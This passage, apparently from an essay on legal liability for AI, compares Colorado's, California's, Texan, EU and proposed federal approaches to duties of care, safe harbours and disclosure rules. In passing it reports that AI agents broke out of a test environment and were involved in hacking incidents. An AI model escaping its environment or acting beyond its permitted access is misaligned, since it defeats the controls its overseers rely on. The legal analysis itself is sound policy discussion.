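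In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, arguing that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and the court order is dated 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and passed it on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

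Supporters of the change wanted to spare firms the cost of assessments and programmes, and to avoid regulating low-stakes uses of software. The bill passed both houses by large majorities. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general among the provisions removed. EPIC also points out that many organisations likely to use such systems are exempt from the new act.

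Most of the complaints about burden concerned the list. A bare duty of reasonable care would have required no annual assessments, and a small landlord using simple software might have satisfied it cheaply. But the list was attached because firms would otherwise have had little idea what the duty required. The legislature dropped both the duty and the list. xAI's constitutional challenge, which attacked the provisions on algorithmic discrimination in particular, gave it another reason to do so.

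Because the 2024 act never took effect, no court decided what reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination involves, and nobody can measure whether the duty would have protected anyone. The act was still a political target two months after its repeal, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration had singled it out in a July 2026 proposal directed at state AI laws.

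### Notices instead of care

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a developer to tell operators what its system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. The developer must also tell them about important updates within a reasonable time. An operator must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Both the developer and the operator must keep records for at least three years.

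Suppose a Colorado property company receives 10,000 rental applications a year, half from white applicants and half from Black applicants with similar incomes and rental histories. Guided by screening software, it accepts 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. The 2024 act would have required the company to consider the risk of discrimination in its yearly assessment, and a careful company would have compared the two groups' acceptance rates. If it had found the gap and done nothing, the attorney general could have sued it for carelessness.

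Under the new act, the company sends explanations to the 4,900 people it rejected. If 2% of them ask for a human review, an employee looks at 98 files, one at a time, and may correct some mistakes. Neither step requires anyone to compare the groups. A rejected applicant can still sue under older discrimination laws, but she would first have to suspect a pattern she can't see from her own letter.

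The new act is tougher in one respect. In discrimination suits under state law, courts must divide fault between developer and operator according to how much each contributed. The act also voids any contract in which one firm promises to cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. Previously, a large developer might have used its bargaining power to make every customer bear the risk.

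The new act also keeps some standards. A "meaningful" human review must be done by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the available evidence and "does not default to the system output". An auditor couldn't confirm all of this from a signature, and the nurse who had 72 seconds for each of the sepsis model's recommendations would probably fail the test. But operators have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and hospitals' treatment decisions are mostly exempt. The sepsis hospital would have to do little more than give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

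The state expects to spend little on enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, about two days' work a week. Until 2030, firms usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the act, though they keep their existing rights. Complying with the act is no defence to breaking any other law.

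The argument about certainty has continued under disclosure rules. The act covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision, a phrase open to the kind of dispute that weakened New York City's Local Law 144. In October 2026 the attorney general proposed a presumption to clarify the phrase, but the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the presumption went beyond the statute. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also complains that businesses can't plan around a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", because it doesn't bind the attorney general. The Chamber wants at least a year to comply. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in the same week.

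The act may not be enforceable in January, because the April court order also covers any replacement law and lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

### From reasonable care to published promises in California

California went through a similar change, though its laws concern catastrophes instead of discrimination. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The "critical harms" it defined included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor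 every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

An earlier draft of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Developers objected that nobody could give it, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, changed the wording to "reasonable care", which courts already knew how to apply.

SB 1047 would also have required courts to consider four things when judging that care: the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of other developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Each was "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that did as much as its rivals could still have lost in court, as the owner of the T.J. Hooper did.

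Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so model size was probably not the decisive objection. Developers had fought the liability in SB 1047 much harder than they fought disclosure.

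SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and contains no duty of care. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and review it every year. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to a tenth of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million if it spent $100 million.

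If a developer's framework promises to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and the developer skips the test, it has broken SB 53 and the state can punish it. But a developer that promises a weak test and runs it has probably complied, so the state has little power over companies that promise too little. Publishing the frameworks does let rivals, journalists and customers compare the promises, and an injured person's lawyer could use a framework to show what the developer knew about a danger.

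### Two European presumptions

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, with presumptions that would have helped injured people. A person suing over an AI system often can't prove that a firm's carelessness affected what the system did. Under the proposal, once she had proved that the firm was careless and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had harmed her, a court would presume that the carelessness had caused that output or failure if this was reasonably likely. In the sepsis case, the patient would have had to prove that the hospital had failed to monitor the system and that a missing alert had led to the loss of her leg. The hospital would then have had to prove that the alert would have been missing even with monitoring.

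This presumption would have had far more effect than Colorado's. It would have made the firm disprove a point that the patient would otherwise have had to prove, while Colorado's presumption favoured a side that already had no burden of proof. Courts could also have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed carelessness if they refused.

Businesses argued that the directive would add cost and overlap with other laws, and governments disagreed about whether they needed it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Injured Europeans will instead rely partly on a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects and, like the withdrawn proposal, gives claimants some help with evidence.

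Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a developer who follows a "harmonised standard" meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request to spell out what the Act requires, and a standard becomes harmonised when the Commission lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A developer may use other methods but has to show that they work.

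The presumption concerns conformity with the AI Act, and national courts may decide for themselves whether a developer took enough care towards a particular patient. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder complained that crushed rock under a Dublin youth centre had swollen and cracked the building. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption that came with a harmonised standard for such materials did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of adequate quality under ordinary sales law. A court hearing a negligence claim about AI could reason the same way.

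### How much should following the list prove?

Legislators who attach a list to a duty of care must choose how much legal protection the list gives. The table orders the options from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of following the list | What an injured person can still argue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | That the list was not enough | California's vetoed SB 1047 |
| Rebuttable presumption | The same, with evidence to overcome the presumption | Colorado's 2024 act, in suits by the attorney general |
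| Safe harbour | That the firm did not really follow the list, or that the protection doesn't cover her claim | Ohio's cybersecurity law |
| Immunity | Only that an exception applies, such as recklessness | Senator Lummis's RISE Act, a proposal |

Compliance already counts as evidence in ordinary negligence cases, so a legislature that wants only this effect needn't do anything.

Ohio has had a true safe harbour for cybersecurity since November 2018. When hackers steal personal data and the victims sue the company in tort for lacking reasonable security, the company has a complete defence if it proves that it had a written cybersecurity programme, followed it, and "reasonably" conformed to a recognised framework, such as those published by NIST or the ISO 27000 family of technical standards. The defence doesn't apply to claims for breach of contract. What a company has to do depends on its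 size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. A court would therefore still have to judge what was reasonable, but it would compare the company with the framework and would not ask whether the framework was good enough.

This trade makes more sense for cybersecurity than for advanced AI. Security engineers have spent decades learning which precautions stop common attacks, so a company that follows their frameworks has usually taken worthwhile steps, but nobody has comparable experience controlling AI agents.

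An early draft of Texas's AI law, in 2024, would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, much as Colorado did. The version that took effect in January 2026 dropped that duty and mainly bans a few intentional acts, such as building an AI system in order to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. It still contains a rebuttable presumption that a firm "used reasonable care as required", but the phrase probably has little effect.

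A second, more important Texan provision lets a firm avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through user feedback, red-teaming, or an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. Following the profile is not enough by itself. The provision usefully rewards firms for looking for faults they might otherwise prefer not to know about. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar defence for firms that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised framework.

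Immunity, at the far end, can protect a firm even if it was careless. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, proposed in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals make with AI tools, if the developers publish their models' specifications. Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity", according to PYMNTS, because developers have to disclose information and doctors and lawyers stay responsible for their advice. But a developer could meet the disclosure condition without making its model safe. If the sepsis developer published an accurate description of a badly designed model, a patient might have a claim against only the doctor who trusted it.

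The more legal protection a firm gets for completing a list of steps, the less reason it has to do anything else. Suppose a developer has completed every listed step and is considering a further test that costs $400,000. The test would remove a 10% chance of a $10 million injury, an expected loss of $1 million, so it is well worth running. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, an injured person might have a 60% chance of winning in court. The developer would then run the test to avoid an expected $600,000 in liability. If compliance creates a presumption of reasonable care, the injured person's chance might fall to 45%, and the developer would still run the test to avoid an expected $450,000. If compliance gives the developer a safe harbour, the chance might be 5%. The developer would then save $400,000 by skipping the test and expect to pay only $50,000 in liability.

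A safe harbour can still help by persuading careless firms to adopt the listed practices. Its overall effect on safety depends on how many such firms there are and how much of the danger the list covers, so a safe harbour is easier to justify for small operators of common products than for the few companies that build the most advanced models.

### Who keeps the list up to date?

An outdated list that protects firms from lawsuits can do more harm than other outdated rules, because it also removes the pressure to do more than the list requires. NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, when most people used AI to produce text and images. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. A firm with a safe harbour based on the 2024 document might have had no legal reason to consider escaping agents until somebody revised it.

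Legislatures have dealt with updates to the frameworks they cite in several ways. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework's publisher revises it. The International Organization for Standardization normally reviews its standards at least every five years, so with Ohio's extra year, a company could be relying on a document that is six years old, or older if the revision takes time. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, which avoids the delay but lets a federal agency change the effect of a Texas law without a vote in Texas. Some state courts object when legislatures hand over their powers like this, particularly to private bodies.

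In Europe, the Commission can remove an inadequate harmonised standard from the *Official Journal*, which ends the presumption that systems meeting the standard comply with the law. If the standards bodies are too slow, the Commission can write its own specifications. It has reason to keep that power, because the bodies missed their first deadline for the AI Act's standards, in April 2025. Under SB 53, each developer is responsible for updating its own list, and a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

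Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, the attorney general would authorise private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. These organisations could rewrite their requirements within weeks. But if developers can choose their certifier, one with weaker requirements may win more customers, and the attorney general would have to notice and withdraw its authority. Mills reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. Legislators had amended the bill several times, so the strength of the protection depends on the final wording.

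Article 40 offers the simplest safeguard against an outdated list, because its presumption applies only to what the technical standard covers. A state could limit a safe harbour in the same way. If a list covered only accuracy tests, the sepsis developer could use it to defend its testing but not its silence about the wording of notes. The legislature could also deny protection for dangers a firm already knew about. Firms would lose certainty only about dangers that the list didn't address or that they had decided to ignore.

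### Congress considers a duty of care

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on liability for AI, but senators had proposed several. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over the harm they cause. That classification would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI disputes. Product liability can still depend on whether a developer took care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticizes the bill, quotes it as making developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care". The committee's summary also lists failure to warn and broken promises about the product as grounds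 for a claim, and would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue too.

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 made liability more urgent. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on them and argued that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had described the bill's test as reckless design for developers and reckless deployment for users (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

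Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. A developer that never thought to check a test environment's internet connection may have been careless without being reckless. After several published incidents, a developer that still didn't check would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the risk. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that ordinary tort law was flexible enough to deal with AI, and that some hacking laws would be hard to apply because they require proof of intent. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

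Another group of senators was discussing something closer to a care audit. On 11 September, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were considering a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

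An official with these powers could judge care before anyone was hurt, which private lawsuits seldom allow. The commerce secretary would need staff who could tell a serious safety argument from long paperwork. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a difficult path for the bill. The negotiators had not published its text by mid-September.

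Their draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft in June proposed to do the same for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The effect on injured people would depend on how Congress defined a state AI law. If the definition covered only statutes such as SB 53, families could keep suing OpenAI for negligence in California. If it also covered state tort law, and only the commerce secretary could enforce the federal duty, families could lose those claims even though the federal law adopted the principle behind them.

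The White House preferred promises from AI companies to a legal duty of care. On 29 September, leaders of AI companies signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which President Trump called "morally binding". The commitment gave injured people no new right to sue.

In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and the liability of AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could still veto whatever they pass.
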